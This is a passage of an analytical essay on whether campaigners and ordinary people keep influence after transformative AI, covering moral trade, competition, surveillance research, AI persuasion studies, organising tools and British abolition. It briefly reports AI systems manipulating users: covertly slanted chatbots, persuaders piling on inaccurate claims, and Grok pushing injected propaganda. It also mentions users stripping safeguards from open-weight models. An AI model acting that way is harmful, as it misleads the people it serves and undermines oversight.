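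Forethought calls this moral trade and compares it to a millionaire trying to buy every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait. He may get most of them despite owning a tiny fraction of the world's wealth, because other people would rather have his money. Environmental groups already make similar deals. In 2006 the Nature Conservancy bought trawling permits and boats from fishermen in central California, who had agreed to support closing large areas of seabed to trawling. The federal government then enforced the closures.

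One reason for small movements to prefer distributed power is that they could make deals with the majority. Suppose one person in 1,000 holds a certain moral view. Ten rulers picked at random would have only about a 1% chance of including anyone who held it. But if everybody kept some wealth, there would always be people willing to pay to advance it. For example, Forethought suggests that a minority who cared about the welfare of digital minds could pay the majority to treat those minds better, as long as doing so was cheap.

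Groups gain most from bargaining when they want different things. Two religious groups who each want all the land for temples to their own god have little to offer each other, but either might reach a deal with people who mainly want clean rivers. Deals may also be easier to reach before people become rich. People of modest means may be content with a comfortable life and not object to what others do with the remaining resources. Forethought warns that once they have every comfort, they may want unlimited amounts of whatever they care about next, which would make them much harder to satisfy.

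Trade requires the minority to have money. If the ten had only 20 each, they could offer at most 200, and the practice would continue even though they hated it just as much. People who had lost most of their share of a much richer economy might still afford cheap causes, but somebody far richer could outbid them.

The law also matters, because it determines who has to pay. If the practice had been illegal from the start, the 90 would have needed to buy permission from the ten. Their 270 would not cover the 500 that the ten wanted (50 each) to put up with it, so the ban would remain however poor the ten were. A movement that wins a vote first may therefore get its way without paying.

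Somebody also has to enforce the deal. Any of the 90 could take the money and carry on as before, and one stubborn person could refuse to stop without a payment of 100. If one of the ten refused to contribute, the other nine could still cover the 360 by paying 40 each, so each of them has a reason to let the others pay, and the deal collapses if they all do. Forethought expects superintelligent AI to find good bargains easily and make contracts unbreakable. No one has built such a contract, and it would work only if something could compel the stronger side to keep its word.

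Threats could make bargaining do more harm than good. If some people are known to pay to end a practice, others have a reason to take it up. Forethought gives the example of Alice, who doesn't care about animals, threatening to mistreat them unless Bob, who does, gives her what she wants. Bob ends up worse off whether or not he gives in. People with scruples probably make fewer threats, so they could lose most of their wealth to people without scruples. If suffering matters more than happiness or takes fewer resources to cause, spending even a small share of resources on carrying out threats could ruin the future. Forethought has not studied threats in depth, and doubts whether everybody would accept a legal system that reliably prevented them.

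### When almost everyone has to comply

Some causes fail if even one actor ignores them. Suppose 1,000 companies, governments and private groups could each do something that advocates want to prevent completely, such as releasing an engineered virus. If each independently has a 0.5% chance of doing it in any year, the chance that all of them refrain that year is 0.995^1,000, or about 0.7%, so at least one does it in about 99% of years.

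| Groups that might still do it | Chance that at least one does it in a year |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99% |
| 500 | 92% |
| 100 | 39% |
| 10 | 5% |
| 1 | 0.5% |

If a campaign permanently won over half of these groups, the yearly chance would fall only from 99% to 92%, whereas persuading half of all food companies to give up cages would help roughly half the hens. Advocates would have to make each group about 500 times less likely to act to bring the risk below 1% a year while all 1,000 still could. Payments would help little, because they would encourage more groups to acquire the ability. A single ruler who agreed with the advocates could stop everyone.

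The groups might not act independently. If most of them relied on the same few AI models, and those models refused to help, one safeguard would restrain hundreds of groups at once, but it could also fail for all of them at once. Open-weight models make such safeguards harder to maintain. AISI points out that developers can't withdraw a model or monitor its use once they have released the weights, and that users can often remove its safeguards. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open model, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack. Wide access to AI makes it harder for one company to control everybody, but it also gives many more people abilities like this.

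### When competition punishes a cause

Competition can defeat a cause that nearly everyone supports. Suppose companies that protect some costly value, such as keeping people in charge of important decisions, own 90% of an economy and grow by 25% a year. Companies that ignore it own the other 10% and grow by 30%. After 56 years the two groups are the same size, and after a century the companies that protect the value own only about 15% of the economy, even if nobody has changed their mind about it.

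David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that he worries about things like family farms, minority languages and children's laughter, which could disappear unless people deliberately protect them. He isn't worried about sight or memory, since they are useful to anyone who competes. Forethought also warns that evolutionary pressures could decide the future even if almost everybody had the same moral views.

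Whether a value survives depends partly on how much people must give up for it over time. A company that gives up some of its growth falls further behind every year, but a nature reserve of fixed size takes up a smaller share of resources as the economy expands. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Duvenaud, argued that even half the Earth's surface would be a negligible part of the solar system's resources, so AI systems could easily leave it to people.

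Duvenaud asked who would make that promise. He compared people to monkeys in a forest beside a growing city. A single city government can decide to protect the forest, but if residents expand the city piece by piece, eventually one of them will live next to the forest and want the last bit of land. He thinks stable good outcomes probably require strong global coordination.

Competition is seldom as ruthless as it could be. Wiblin observed that countries don't spend 90% of their income on weapons, and Duvenaud agreed that history has mostly been somewhere between total competition and total control. A law that binds all companies in a country can also remove the competitive disadvantage among them, though not against companies abroad.

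### Would full-time activists weaken a country?

Duvenaud believes governments could face similar pressure over the right to protest. People without jobs would have far more free time. If they lived on a state income, their main way of getting richer would be to persuade the government to pay their group more, so many would become full-time activists. Most people who might block a road now have to go to work. If 30% or 40% of the population did not, he argues, a state that tolerated as much disruption as democracies do today would collapse. In 80,000 Hours' summary, democracies could be at a disadvantage against governments that restrict civil liberties.

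Duvenaud cites the political scientist Allan Dafoe's account of Prussia to show that competition can change how rulers treat people. In the 1700s Prussia began to educate its people, although the elite disliked the idea, because armies with muskets needed soldiers with some schooling. If military competition gave rulers a reason to strengthen their people then, it might give them a reason to weaken them when machines fight better.

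Pensioners are a reason to doubt that unemployed people would behave as Duvenaud expects. Many have plenty of free time and depend on state payments, but few block roads in protest. They do organise, as AARP's influence shows, but mostly through elections and lobbying, which don't disrupt the economy. If everyone received the same amount, as Alaskans do from their oil fund, it would also be impossible for one group to demand more for itself at the others' expense, although everyone could still press for a larger payment.

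It is also unclear how much a country would gain by suppressing protest. A government that silences its critics may take longer to discover its mistakes, and automated factories could keep working during protests. Wiblin doubted that international rivalry would be fierce enough to force a government to take away its people's freedoms, especially if people still had wealth to defend them with.

Research conflicts on a related question, whether competition between states limits what they can spend on their citizens' welfare. According to Duvenaud, one paper presented at a conference he helped organise argued that it does. Another modelled a world with two powers and found a stable situation in which both still spent a great deal on welfare, but that result may not hold among thirty powers.

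Wiblin also noticed a tension in the argument, which has people losing political power just as they become better able to cause trouble. Duvenaud replied that governments would crack down because the activists were so effective. If he is right, a movement strong enough to force concessions could also convince a government that protest is too dangerous to allow. He also expects crackdowns to become easier. In 2022 Canadian lorry drivers protested against vaccine rules by parking in Ottawa and sounding their horns for weeks, which would be harder to do for people who no longer drove lorries.

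### Elections without influence

An election gives people power only if its result can change what happens. Duvenaud compares citizens after the AI transition with British monarchs, who kept the throne while Parliament gradually took over the important decisions. He imagines voters electing politicians who promise to protect jobs from AI, then finding that those politicians have no workable way to do it. At the next election, they choose someone else who makes the same promise and also fails.

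In some countries, voters might lose influence to the companies that replaced them as taxpayers. The change could be large, because taxes on employment made up just over 67% of government revenue in the US in 2024 and 46% in Britain, according to Dorrell.

In countries where nobody overrules the voters, politicians might want to keep their promises but fear that slowing down would leave their country behind. Campaigners could replace the whole government and still achieve nothing, because the next one would face the same rivals, so they would need an agreement between countries.

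Decisions that went against powerful people are better evidence of whether voters still have influence than turnout or the number of parties, which are weak evidence. If the government sometimes loses in court and obeys the ruling, or a legislature passes a law that the largest AI company opposed and the company obeys it, power is still distributed to some extent.

### Which aims need a common rule?

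Widely held power favours causes on which campaigners can make gains by persuading one decision-maker at a time. The table compares what they would gain from winning over half of the relevant people, companies or governments.

| Aim | What winning over half achieves | What else the campaign needs |
|---|---|---|
| Getting food companies to treat hens better | Roughly half of the benefit, if the companies are similar in size | More pledges, or a law |
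| Preserving a language or way of life | Most of the benefit, if the half includes those who want to live that way | Income, land and neighbours who leave them alone |
| Keeping people in charge of important decisions | Some benefit at first, which competition may wear away | The same rule for every serious competitor |
| Preventing anyone from releasing an engineered virus | Very little | Inspection and enforcement everywhere |

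Moral trade depends on protection from threats, which also needs central enforcement. If nobody can stop extortion, the people who care most about animals or digital minds become the easiest to exploit.

An authority could stop everyone from doing one thing without controlling everything else. Governments could create a body to inspect laboratories for dangerous viruses, give it no authority over speech or religion, and require many countries to agree before it gained new powers. But it would need enough force to override even the strongest countries, or its rules would apply only to weaker ones. Duvenaud thinks global coordination is probably necessary but calls it very scary, because people could be stuck with a bad version of it. Campaigners who want such a body would also have to decide who could stop it.

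## Does AI help organisers more than it helps those who oppose them?

Organisers and the governments or companies they oppose can often use the same AI, but they need it for different things. A government mainly wants to know who is about to cause trouble, so that it can stop them. A movement has to win people over, agree on what it wants and get its members to turn up. The best evidence on surveillance suggests that AI helps governments more, although it covers only one country and one kind of AI. In the largest set of persuasion experiments so far, AI was more persuasive than every group of people it was compared with, and either side can use it this way. AI tools for organising look promising, but hardly anyone has tested them on a real movement.

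### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The research on Chinese facial recognition that Carvalho cites is *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023). It uses news reports of 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020 and almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. In about 28,000 of the contracts, police and other security agencies bought from facial recognition companies. One police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that would cover at least 30 million people.

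Security agencies bought more facial recognition in the three months after unrest. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a number usually varies), purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. Purchases had hardly risen before the unrest, so the agencies seem to have been reacting to it rather than preparing for it. To check whether something else, such as a booming local economy, was causing both unrest and purchases, the researchers looked at unrest they could predict from the local weather and from whether people were protesting elsewhere in China that day. Purchases rose after that unrest too, by more than 0.3 standard deviations.

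It is harder to tell whether facial recognition worked, because governments buy it where they expect unrest. To address this, Beraja and colleagues studied what happened when the weather favoured unrest. In places whose security agencies had one standard deviation more facial recognition, such weather had about a quarter less effect on unrest. Where agencies had also bought more high-resolution cameras, the effect fell by half. Cameras alone made no difference, and neither did AI bought by other public bodies such as hospitals and schools.

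Police departments hired fewer officers in the year after they bought AI, and more of the new recruits worked at desks. Crowds have often won when officers refused to act against them, so a force with fewer officers on the street may be harder to win over. The contracts also helped the companies that sold the AI. Within two years of a first contract that followed unrest, a company had produced nearly 50% more software and was about three times as likely to start exporting. A protest in one Chinese city could therefore help improve the equipment that police buy in another country.

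Cities did not receive facial recognition at random, so other differences between them may explain part of the effect. The simplest version of the estimate is only borderline significant. Only about a quarter of the incidents were protests and the rest were demands or threats, but the results look similar for all three. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability. Their data end before governments could use chatbots to read and summarise millions of messages.

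In February 2025 OpenAI said it had banned accounts that appeared to be developing a tool to do something like this. The users had asked ChatGPT for help with code and sales material for software that would watch social media for anti-China protests in Western countries and report them to the Chinese authorities. OpenAI could close the accounts, but the tool apparently ran on a version of Llama, Meta's downloadable model, which OpenAI couldn't switch off.

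In Russia, police have used facial recognition against individual protesters. Reuters reviewed more than 2,000 court cases in 2023 and found that the technology had played an important part in the arrests of hundreds of protesters. Police picked up some people in the Moscow metro before they reached a demonstration. People who expect this may decide to stay at home, and they will not appear in court records or news reports.

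*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares Sfera, the Moscow metro's surveillance system, with five others, including number-plate cameras in the United States, facial recognition vans in Britain and the platform that Chinese police use to monitor people in Xinjiang. The researchers expected the features that make repression easier to differ sharply between democracies and autocracies, but they found the same features in both, in different combinations. Governments reused administrative records for policing, regulators left gaps, and staff ignored rules meant to keep a person in charge of decisions.

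Sania and colleagues also found that systems could escape oversight. Security agencies often faced no formal checks, and when several organisations shared a system, each could blame the others. Six hand-picked cases can't show how common this is or whether the systems reduced protest, but they suggest that a democracy could build many of these systems before anyone in power wanted to use them against protesters.

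### Can AI out-argue people?

A movement that can't force a decision may still change people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well people and AI do this, in four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

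The researchers gave the human side several advantages. They ran a tournament among 1,154 ordinary people and kept roughly the best tenth. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the topics and were paid to prepare. All the experts could win prizes of up to £1,000.

| Persuader | Average change in opinion, compared with the control group (points) |
|---|---|
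| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of the persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI restricted to human speed and message length | about 10 |
| AI | about 13 |

The coaching let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their improvement was small enough that it could have been chance.

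AI won mainly because it could say more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When AI had to write short messages at human speed, it only tied with the coached debaters, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up. An honest campaign therefore can't rely on its audience to punish an opponent's chatbot for lying.

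In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, they gave about 7p more after talking to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years, and about 21p more after talking to AI. A small charity could presumably use the same technique without hiring a fundraising firm.

Most of the effect on opinions wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. The effect on donations had disappeared. If people need regular reminders, the advantage goes to whoever can reach them regularly. The owner of an assistant that people use every day can have it raise the subject at any time, while a movement may manage only one conversation before an election.

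The participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to the conversation, whereas most people who receive a campaign message can ignore it. The human persuaders were strangers to the participants. Movements have traditionally recruited through friends, workmates and congregations, and the experiments don't show whether AI would be more persuasive than someone the listener already trusts.

### What would a ruler do with cheap persuasion?

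Kunievsky (2025) uses a mathematical model in *Polarization by Design* to study what opinions a ruling elite would want the public to hold if it could change them cheaply. The model has two possible policies, and the elite needs majority support to carry out either. The policy it prefers can change between periods as circumstances change. The elite can pay to shift public support, and the cost rises disproportionately with the size of the shift.

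One might expect the elite to make everybody agree with it. But a large majority for today's policy becomes an obstacle if the elite wants the opposite policy tomorrow. Suppose that shifting support by x percentage points costs x², and the elite gains more than 400 from getting its way. At present, 70% of people support policy A, which the elite also favours, but there is an even chance that it will prefer policy B next year. If it waits, it may have to move opinion by 20 points, at a cost of 400, so the expected cost is 200. If it moves support down to 60% now, it pays 100, then has an even chance of paying another 100 next year. The expected total is 150. (The numbers are invented, but they follow the model's logic.)

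Kunievsky proves that, in a model with a single elite, the elite never moves opinion away from an even split, and that cheaper persuasion makes it move opinion towards an even split faster. Dividing people saves the elite money even when they already agree with it. In this model, opinion is "polarised" when the two sides are similar in size, whether or not they hate each other.

Competition between elites can lead to more public agreement instead of less. Suppose two elites with opposite aims take turns in power, and each gains 400 from getting its way. An evenly divided public is dangerous for whichever elite is in power, because the rival can tip opinion when its turn comes. If moving opinion by x points costs x², the rival benefits from tipping it whenever that takes a shift of less than 20 points. The first elite can therefore protect a policy by raising support for it to 70%, since bringing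 support back down to 50% would cost the rival the full 400 it stood to gain.

This protection fails if persuasion becomes cheap enough. In the table, the cost of persuasion falls for both elites while the value of a policy stays at 400.

| Cost of moving opinion by x points | How far the rival would pay to move it | Support needed to protect a policy |
|---|---|---|
| x² | just under 20 points | 70% |
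| x²/4 | just under 40 points | 90% |
| x²/16 | any distance | no level is enough |

In the last row, even unanimous support can't stop the rival. In Kunievsky's computer simulations of longer contests, both elites likewise push the public back towards an even split when persuasion is cheap. Neither elite gains a lasting advantage, but the public ends up more divided.

The model is not based on data, and it leaves out organised groups. Only the elite in power can shift public opinion in it. A movement that used the same technology to keep its supporters united might make their opinions harder to change. The model also assumes that rulers need majority support. If they no longer did, they would have no reason to spend anything on shifting opinion in either direction, and a movement could win over the whole public without changing policy.

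### Can AI help people organise?

Harvard's Nonviolent Action Lab held a workshop in December 2024 on what AI could do for democracy movements. The 19 participants included activists, social scientists and technologists. According to Chenoweth's report, they thought AI might help organisers to track the police during a protest and plan escape routes, spot infiltrators, settle internal disputes, and learn from past movements that had faced similar repression. They also discussed using bots to waste a government's resources.

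Activists used AI to examine millions of hours of footage from cameras in Russian polling stations during the 2018 presidential election. An algorithm counted the people who entered, voted and left, and flagged unusual movements near the ballot boxes, which helped the activists identify likely ballot stuffing. The software worked, but the activists depended on the government for the footage, and the government then stopped releasing election footage to the public.

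The participants worried about several other problems. A company or a government may be able to read plans that organisers keep on the company's AI platform. Tools often work badly in less common languages, and internet shutdowns make many of them useless, although small models can run offline. AI also learns from what people publish, so censorship can affect its answers. For instance, Russian-language writing about the war in Ukraine differs greatly in tone and vocabulary from Ukrainian writing.

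The workshop recommended training for activists, a network to connect them with programmers, a code of conduct, and research on whether any of this helps. Its report contains no measurements of whether AI has made a movement more likely to win.

The evidence is better on a narrower task, helping people who disagree find something they can all accept. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), by Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes a system called the Habermas Machine. Members of a small group first write down their opinions privately. One AI model drafts several statements that might represent the whole group. A second predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system presents the one that does best in a simulated vote. The members then criticise this statement, and the system revises it in response.

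More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in the experiments. They preferred the AI's statements to ones written by a human mediator 56% of the time, and agreement within groups rose by about 8 percentage points on average. The revised statements also took account of criticism from the minority. However, the AI's lead was modest, and the human mediators were ordinary participants. The system didn't check whether people's claims were true, and nobody had to give up anything valuable to reach agreement.

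Other experiments suggest that AI can improve a conversation without steering people towards a particular conclusion. Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues (2024), in *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, describe one in which AI suggested politer wording to Americans arguing about gun control. They accepted about two thirds of the suggestions, and when they did, they rated the conversations more highly and showed more respect for their opponents' right to disagree. In another, adding AI to political discussions among groups of Afghan men and women led the women to contribute a wider range of ideas.

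In early 2025, a similar but much larger exercise took place around Bowling Green, Kentucky. Nearly 8,000 residents proposed ideas online for the area's future and voted on one another's suggestions more than a million times. AI tools from Google's Jigsaw unit then sorted and summarised the results. Residents agreed on far more than many people expected. But local leaders had invited the exercise and were free to ignore it. A government can learn what people want from an AI summary, but a movement still has to make it respond.

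### When each person gains too little to bother

Many groups never organise, even though their members agree, because nobody finds it worth the effort. The economist Mancur Olson explained this problem in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). If a campaign would help a million people slightly, each of them would rather somebody else did the work. A few companies with a lot at stake can organise far more easily.

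Suppose an electricity company overcharges 200,000 customers by £30 a year each, or £6 million in total. A legal challenge would cost £500,000, which is £5 each if half of them contribute. But a customer might need three hours to discover the overcharge, understand her contract and find others who want to sue, and few people would spend that long to get back £30.

A personal AI representative, an AI system that knows someone's circumstances and wishes and has permission to act for her within limits, could do most of that work. It could read her bills, contact other customers' representatives, compare lawyers and ask whether she wants to join, and she might spend only a minute on it herself. Representatives could do the same for tenants in different buildings, freelancers who work for the same app, or patients with a rare disease.

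Even when organising is cheaper, people are still tempted to let others pay. With a conditional pledge, each customer promises 5 but pays only if 100,000 people sign, so nobody wastes money on a campaign that never starts. A customer might still hope that enough others sign without her, but if only those who sign can claim a refund, she can't benefit without signing.

The company also has AI, and could use it to break up the group. Suppose 110,000 customers sign. The company would owe them 3.3 million if it lost. But the pledge would collapse if just 10,001 of them withdrew, and paying them 35 each to do so would cost the company about 350,000. AI would make it easy to work out who would accept and to approach them privately. To prevent this, the customers would have to make their pledges binding, which means a court would have to enforce them.

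A network of representatives would also hold information very useful to the police: who has a grievance, what each person would be willing to do about it and how many others would have to act before that person joined in. In a country where people can be imprisoned for protesting, they might be safer if nobody had collected this information.

Even in a safe country, support that takes no effort may not impress anyone. A politician who receives 100,000 messages from AI representatives won't know whether the people behind them would give up an evening, let alone change their vote. AI representatives can also coordinate a strike only among people who still have jobs.

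### Does the advantage disappear once everyone has the same AI?

Under some conditions, the effects of AI cancel out when both sides have it. Suppose a campaign's chance of success equals its share of the total effort on both sides. If organisers put in 20 units of effort and their opponents put in 80, the organisers have a 20% chance. If AI makes everyone ten times as productive, the figures become 200 and 800, and the chance is still 20%.

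The result changes if AI helps one side with a problem that the other side doesn't have. A tool that helps strangers organise is very useful to an electricity company's customers but not to the company, which already has a legal department and a chief executive. The table uses invented numbers to show how much such differences could matter.

| Situation | Organisers' effort | Opponents' effort | Chance that organisers succeed |
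|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has AI | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| AI makes both sides ten times as productive | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Opponents have an AI system twice as good | 200 | 1,600 | 11% |
| Both have the same AI, which also triples the number of organisers | 600 | 800 | 43% |
| The same, but opponents arrest or frighten away five out of six organisers | 100 | 800 | 11% |

The third row also covers opponents who have the same model as organisers but run more copies of it. If opponents do have a better model, even a brief advantage may have permanent effects. The best models that movements can download are several months behind the leading ones, and a government needs far less time than that to arrest a movement's leaders.

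The two sides' use of AI comes closest to cancelling out in persuasion, but one side can still win. *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), by the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman, found that competing arguments changed each other's influence without eliminating it, and that strong arguments did better than weak ones that people heard more often. The study predates chatbots, and no participant in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues heard from persuasive AI on both sides.

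Sometimes both sides ruin a public consultation by flooding it with fake comments. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telecoms, asked the public whether to repeal its net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic equally. It received more than 22 million comments. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies was responsible for about 8.5 million, and a 19-year-old student who supported the rules submitted another 7.7 million.

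The two sides had roughly equal numbers of fake comments, but these hurt the public more than the broadband companies, which still had lobbyists who could meet the commissioners in person. The comment process was one of the few ways most of the public could reach the commissioners, and it had become almost worthless. AI can now write millions of comments that all sound different, so regulators may find it even harder to pick out the real ones. Regulators could verify people's identities, but that would again create a list of who opposes what.

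### Who controls the adviser?

People who use AI to decide what to think or whether to join a campaign also depend on whoever controls it. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if everybody had equal access, a supplier could gain power by choosing which positions its models will argue for. A movement might find that the best system will write speeches for its opponents but refuse to help with a boycott.

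An AI adviser can also influence people who haven't asked it to take a side. In a study published in 2025, Jillian Fisher and colleagues at the University of Washington tested this with 299 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans. Participants gave their views on unfamiliar political questions or divided a city's budget between services. Some used a chatbot that the researchers had secretly given a liberal or conservative slant. After a few exchanges, members of both parties moved towards the chatbot's position, even when it conflicted with their own party's. People who said they knew more about AI moved less.

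For ordinary chatbots, the evidence of political bias is more mixed. Summerfield and colleagues report that models often leaned progressive and libertarian when researchers made them choose between fixed answers to political questions, but that the same kind of model usually gave balanced answers or refused to take sides in normal conversations. But refusing can still favour one side, and critics complained that some models treated aggressors and victims as equivalent or went along with censorship by repressive governments.

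A supplier can change its model's behaviour overnight. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. The company blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. Users noticed almost immediately because the replies were so strange. They would have found it much harder to notice if Grok had instead made every protest sound slightly more dangerous or every legal challenge slightly less likely to succeed.

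Outsiders could test whether a system treats campaigns differently by asking it the same question about many of them and comparing the answers. This would be easier if companies had to publish their models' instructions and give independent testers access. People could also consult AI advisers from different suppliers, or run an open model themselves. Few would do this for everyday questions, so the safest arrangement probably includes unions, churches and other groups that check the advice for their members.

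### When one side can make arrests

Good advice and good organisation help less against an opponent that can lock people up. During the Hong Kong protests of 2019, police and protesters each wanted to identify people on the other side, but only the police could arrest those they identified. Some officers stopped wearing visible identification, and a protester named Colin Cheung experimented with facial recognition software that could identify officers from photographs. The police arrested him, and he believed the software was the reason.

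In a country with working courts, identifying an officer who beat someone could have led to a prosecution. The same software would then have given protesters some protection, because somebody with more power than the police would have acted on the identification.

Movements under repressive governments can still benefit from AI that doesn't depend on a court. Software that detects spying on a phone or translates a banned book can help even if the authorities object to it. Exiles can run larger systems abroad to process evidence of abuses and send it to foreign governments. But whatever a movement makes easy for new members also becomes easy for informers. A chatbot that recruits 10,000 strangers will probably also recruit a few police officers, and one officer with the membership list could do more harm than thousands of new members could make up for.

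## Can advocates win for those who have no bargaining power?

Farmed hens can't strike, vote or sue, so any improvement in their lives depends on people who choose to act for them. People whose work nobody needed after transformative AI would be better placed, since they could still speak and perhaps vote, but they would have far less to withhold than workers and soldiers have today. Groups in a weak position have sometimes won a great deal. The most impressive example is probably the abolition of slavery in the British Empire, although historians disagree about how much credit to give British campaigners and enslaved people who rebelled.

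### Petitions against the slave trade

Kaufmann and Pape (1999), in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, asked why Britain turned against the Atlantic slave trade, which it dominated. British ships carried 52% of the enslaved Africans who crossed the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, and by 1805 British colonies produced 55% of the world's sugar.

In 1787 campaigners against the slave trade founded a committee in London to coordinate local groups, and the next year they sent Parliament 102 petitions with more than 60,000 signatures. In 1791 and 1792 they sent another 519, with about 390,000 signatures. That was equal to nearly a fifth of the country's adult men and more than the number of people who had elected the Parliament. Some people signed against their own interests. In Sheffield, 769 cutlers told Parliament in 1789 that they expected to lose exports to Africa but wanted the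 slave trade to end anyway.

The House of Commons voted against the slave trade in 1792, but the House of Lords shelved the bill. Then the French Revolution made conservatives afraid of every reform, and bills to abolish the trade failed six times between 1795 and 1805. The government banned meetings of more than 50 people, opened letters and arrested reformers, but it left religious organisations alone, so the abolitionists kept their network.

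Parliament finally banned the British slave trade in 1807. In 1833, after 5,020 more petitions with nearly 1.5 million signatures, it voted to free enslaved people in the West Indian colonies. They still had to work for their owners as "apprentices" until another round of petitions and meetings ended this in 1838.

### What Britain gave up

Kaufmann and Pape estimate that suppressing the slave trade cost Britain an average of 1.78% of its national income a year from 1808 to 1867. About 5,000 British people also died, mostly from disease. For comparison, rich countries gave an average of 0.23% of national income in development aid between 1975 and 1996, excluding aid that recipients had to spend in the donor country.

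| Source of loss | Share of national income (yearly average) |
|---|---|
| Naval patrols, diplomacy and courts | 0.05% |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09% |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08% |
| The slave trade itself, including supplies to slave traders | 0.55% |
| Lower exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
| Lower exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% |
| Less sugar for British ships to carry | 0.23% |
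| Higher sugar prices for British consumers | 0.24% |

These items add up to 1.95%, more than the published total. The difference equals the figure for exports to West Africa, which may overlap with supplies to slave traders. Most of the cost is trade that Britain gave up, so the estimate depends on a guess about how much Britain would otherwise have traded. It also counts as a sacrifice the income Britain lost by no longer selling people. But British sugar did suffer. By 1850 Britain's share of world production had fallen from 55% to 15%, and the government had stepped up its patrols.

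### Why Parliament agreed

Most of the campaign's support came from Protestant Dissenters, such as Baptists, Quakers and Methodists, who worshipped outside the Church of England. The three largest Dissenting groups made up only about 3.5% of adults in 1807 and 6% in the mid-1830s. Kaufmann and Pape think the Dissenters won because of their position between more powerful factions.

Politicians often trade votes by supporting each other's favourite measures, a practice called logrolling. The abolitionists agreed about slavery but not about much else, so they had no votes to offer on other issues. They could offer respectability instead. By ending the slave trade, the aristocrats who ran Parliament could show that they listened to the public, and this threatened their position much less than giving more people the vote would. Kaufmann and Pape call the arrangement a "saintly logroll". They expect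 one to form when rulers are insecure, the cause makes them look better, and campaigners can work with more than one party.

The campaigners gained electoral power in 1832, when Parliament extended the vote to many middle-class men. Dissenters then made up about 21% of the electorate. Between 1835 and 1857, the gap between the two main parties ranged from 4 to 16 percentage points. A party 10 points ahead would lose its lead if a quarter of the Dissenters switched from it to its rival. In 1841 a Whig government proposed to cut the duties that kept out foreign sugar, much of which slaves had grown. Thirty-three of its own MPs deserted it, and the government fell.

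Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), by contrast, describes a study by Gwee and Tan of parliamentary votes on whether to end the naval patrols. They found that ideology was the main reason MPs supported the patrols. Both explanations could be right, since an MP may have sincerely hated slavery and kept his seat because his voters hated it too.

People opposed slavery out of fear and guilt as well as compassion. Many Dissenters feared that God would punish Britain for its sins, and *The Moral Geography of British Anti-Slavery Responsibilities* (2012) argues that a sense of national complicity was crucial in persuading people to sign petitions or give up sugar grown by slaves. If people in power after the transition were moved by a similar sense of complicity, they might do a good deal for citizens whose jobs they had automated, but much less for equally poor people in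 another country.

### The Jamaican revolt

Enslaved people fought for their own freedom before Parliament acted. In Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, they rose up in 1791 and won their freedom by force. In Jamaica, a strike over Christmas 1831 turned into an uprising known as the Baptist War. Age of Revolutions' *Revolutionary Jamaica* (2017) estimates that 20,000 to 60,000 of the island's 300,000 enslaved people took part. According to Ward's *Demographic trends in late-slavery Jamaica, 1817-32* (2022), they damaged about a tenth of the island's sugar estates. Troops needed several weeks to defeat them. Ward puts the reported number of enslaved people killed at around 500. Understanding Slavery's *Bussa and Christmas Rebellions* puts it at around 900 and says the authorities executed more than 300 others.

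The authorities hanged Samuel Sharpe, a leader of the revolt, in May 1832. A week later Parliament appointed a committee to consider abolition. Age of Revolutions argues that enslaved people won emancipation through revolt and that British abolitionism mainly served as propaganda. Ward also thinks Parliament acted because of the revolt, to prevent further disorder. The historian João Pedro Marques disagrees, and calls the emphasis on revolts an "overinterpretation" in *Who Abolished Slavery?*, a collection edited by Drescher and Emmer.

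Timing can't settle the dispute, because Parliament widened the electorate within weeks of appointing the committee. At the next election, voters elected between 140 and 200 MPs who had promised to support emancipation. Neither the revolts in Barbados in 1816 and Demerara in 1823 nor the petitions of the 1820s had led to emancipation. The revolt and the campaign also strengthened each other. Ward argues that the Jamaican rebels acted partly because they had heard that British abolitionists now demanded immediate freedom. After the revolt, planters' militias burned down chapels and tried to court-martial two missionaries, which outraged churchgoing voters in Britain.

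Abolition is an imperfect example of winning without bargaining power, because enslaved people could stop work and burn estates, and their British allies could bring down a government. A similar campaign would be much weaker if machines did the work and voters no longer chose the government.

### Pensioners and hens

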